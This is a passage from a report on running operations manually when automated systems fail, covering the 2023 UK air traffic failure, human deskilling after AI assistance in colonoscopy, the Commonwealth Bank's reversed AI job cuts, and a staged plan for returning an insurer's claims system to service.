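Controllers still had about four hours of stored flight data, which became less accurate as aircraft changed their speed or route. Staff therefore used the terminals mainly to update flights already in the air, and NERL arranged with Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, to limit new departures.

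| Time | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:20 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 | NERL begins to ease the limits |
| 18:03 | No limits remain |

This fallback protected safety by slowing the intake, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. But it affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, and about 95,000 faced delays of over three hours. The review put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

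Much of the delay came from the way NERL brought in its engineers. It was a public holiday, so the engineer with detailed knowledge of the system was on call at home. After trying to fix the fault remotely, the engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. Under NERL's procedure, staff escalated the problem one level of expertise at a time. They did not ask for a design expert until more than three hours after the failure, or for the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four. The manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of the call.

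The restarts had failed because the faulty plan was still first in the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the software, it received the same plan and shut down again. Before restarting an automated system, an organisation should therefore find out which cases were in progress and remove any that might have caused the failure.

Ideally, staff would have had to handle only one flight plan manually. NERL argued that the software couldn't tell whether one plan or many were faulty, and that the error prevented it from passing the plan to a person. The reviewers still concluded that the design should have handled such data better, for example by quarantining it. Their view is more persuasive, because a system could set aside one plan and shut down only if several more failed. NERL's concern is a reason to limit the number of plans set aside to a few.

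NERL estimated that manual handling could reach 80% of the software's capacity if it employed about 200 more staff for the busiest seven months of the year, at an annual cost of £10.75 million. Even if the extra staff prevented all the losses, they would pay for themselves only if a failure this costly happened every seven to nine years. NERL also expected more data-entry mistakes, and the reviewers agreed that the expansion was not justified.

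The reviewers were more interested in getting experts to the site sooner. NERL calculated that having system experts on site at all times would take 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The reviewers suggested covering only busy periods, such as the summer. Calling the manufacturer earlier would have cost far less than either staffing option.

Airlines and airports also wanted an earlier warning. They could first question NERL directly at 11:45, more than three hours after the failure, and several had learned of the failure from the media. NERL worried that warning them about problems it might soon fix would cause needless disruption, but the reviewers recommended earlier notice and regular updates. NERL also ended its briefings once the limits were lifted, although airlines took until the following weekend to complete the rerouted journeys. An organisation should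 keep people informed until the backlog is cleared, which may be long after the repair.

### Loss of skill

Staff who supervise an automated system may gradually lose the ability to do its work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in factories and aircraft. She argued that experienced operators may lose their expertise after years of monitoring a machine, because people lose physical skills they don't use and find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

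Operators also lack a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine has no time to do this and must act on very little information. This is less of a problem for someone taking over insurance claims, which come with their own documents, than for someone taking over from an AI agent halfway through a complicated repair.

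The loss of manual skills may not appear for years. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience. Her paper is mainly an argument drawing on earlier research, so it doesn't show how quickly skills fade in office work.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps (growths in the bowel). The centres used the AI on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

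Before the introduction of AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a smaller share than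 they had found without it in the first. The AI may have only partly made up for lost skill, but a change in patients could also explain this. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed almost the same.

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23%, so a real loss is still possible. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

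A sudden fallback is closer to the Polish situation, because staff have to work alone right after relying on the software. But doctors in both studies did every examination themselves, with AI only pointing out possible polyps. Claims staff whose system decides everything get no practice, and neither study shows how much skill they would lose. Direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI is scarce, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study.

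Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or to give them a simulator if that was impossible. She added that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

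The insurer can fit this practice into its daily check of 100 claims, which already takes 25 hours of staff time. If it spreads the check across the 15 people it would need in a fallback, each would decide six or seven claims a day, taking about an hour and 40 minutes. They should decide each claim before seeing the system's answer, which would make the check independent and give them the unassisted practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

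### Commonwealth Bank's reversal of job cuts

Falling back to manual handling is even harder if the people who did the work have left. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that calls increased and managers had to arrange overtime.

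The Finance Sector Union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank then conceded that workloads had risen and that it still needed the jobs. The chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank had apologised to staff. According to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, staff could keep their roles, move to other roles or leave voluntarily.

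The original figure should have raised doubts. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls for each of the 45 jobs. If a full-time employee does 35 hours of productive work a week, each call would have had to last about 47 minutes to fill that time. The bank may have counted other savings, but the drop in calls alone could hardly have justified the cuts.

Customers may have had other reasons to phone, so the rise in calls doesn't prove that the bot worked badly, but the bank needed the staff either way. It could reverse its decision within weeks because it acted before it had lost the whole group. If all the staff had left, the bank would have had to recruit and train replacements while the calls kept coming.

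The bank continued to cut jobs after the reversal. *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* (Henderson, 2026) reports about 120 further losses after an earlier round of about 300, though automation directly affected only six of the 43 jobs being cut at the bank's subsidiary Bankwest. An organisation planning such cuts should measure the workload through at least one busy period, then subtract from the number of staff it can spare those it would need if work returned to manual handling.

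### Returning to automation in stages

A growing backlog puts managers under pressure to switch the system back on as soon as engineers have repaired it. The insurer should therefore write down the conditions for switching it back on, and a rule for stopping, before the pressure begins. Someone other than the manager responsible for the backlog should decide whether the system has met those conditions.

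In the first stage, which engineers often call shadow mode, the repaired system and people both decide leak claims, but only the people's decisions count. When the two disagree, a third person finds out which was right. The six people in reserve would produce more than 300 comparisons in two days. If the insurer accepts up to 15 system errors in 300, a system that is back to its normal 3% error rate will pass about 98% of the time, and one that still gets 10% wrong will almost never pass.

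The comparison can mislead in two ways. If staff have been taking urgent claims first, it will overrepresent those claims, so the insurer should add a random sample of the others. If the system and staff rely on the same false information, they will reach the same wrong answer, and nobody will look at the case again.

Shadow mode also can't show what happens when decisions take effect. For example, the system may decide a claim correctly and then pay it twice. So in the later stages, the insurer gives the system a growing share of real claims.

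| Stage | Claims the system decides | What people check | Return all leak claims to people if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, two days | None with effect | At least 300 comparisons | The system makes more than 15 errors in 300 |
| 5% of claims, one week | 20 a day | Every decision | At least 7 of the 100 decisions are wrong |
| 25% of claims, one week | 100 a day | 20 a day, chosen at random | At least 7 of 100 are wrong |
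| All leak claims | 400 a day | 20 a day for a week, then the usual sample | At least 7 of 100 are wrong |

A single severe error at any stage also stops the return. The software should choose the system's share of claims at random, because if it picks the simplest ones, the error rate will look low until difficult claims arrive.

With only six people, this cautious schedule would let the backlog grow by almost 2,400 claims during the 12 working days before the system takes over fully. The insurer could shorten the third stage to one day and still check as many claims if it checked all 100 decisions. But it would have less time to notice problems that develop slowly, such as complaints from customers whose payments never arrived. A shorter timetable makes sense if the delay is hurting customers more than a few wrong decisions would.

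The backlog should go through the repaired system last and in batches. Running 2,000 old claims through it on the first morning would clear the queue, but if the repair had failed, it would also create as many wrong decisions as the original fault did in a working week.
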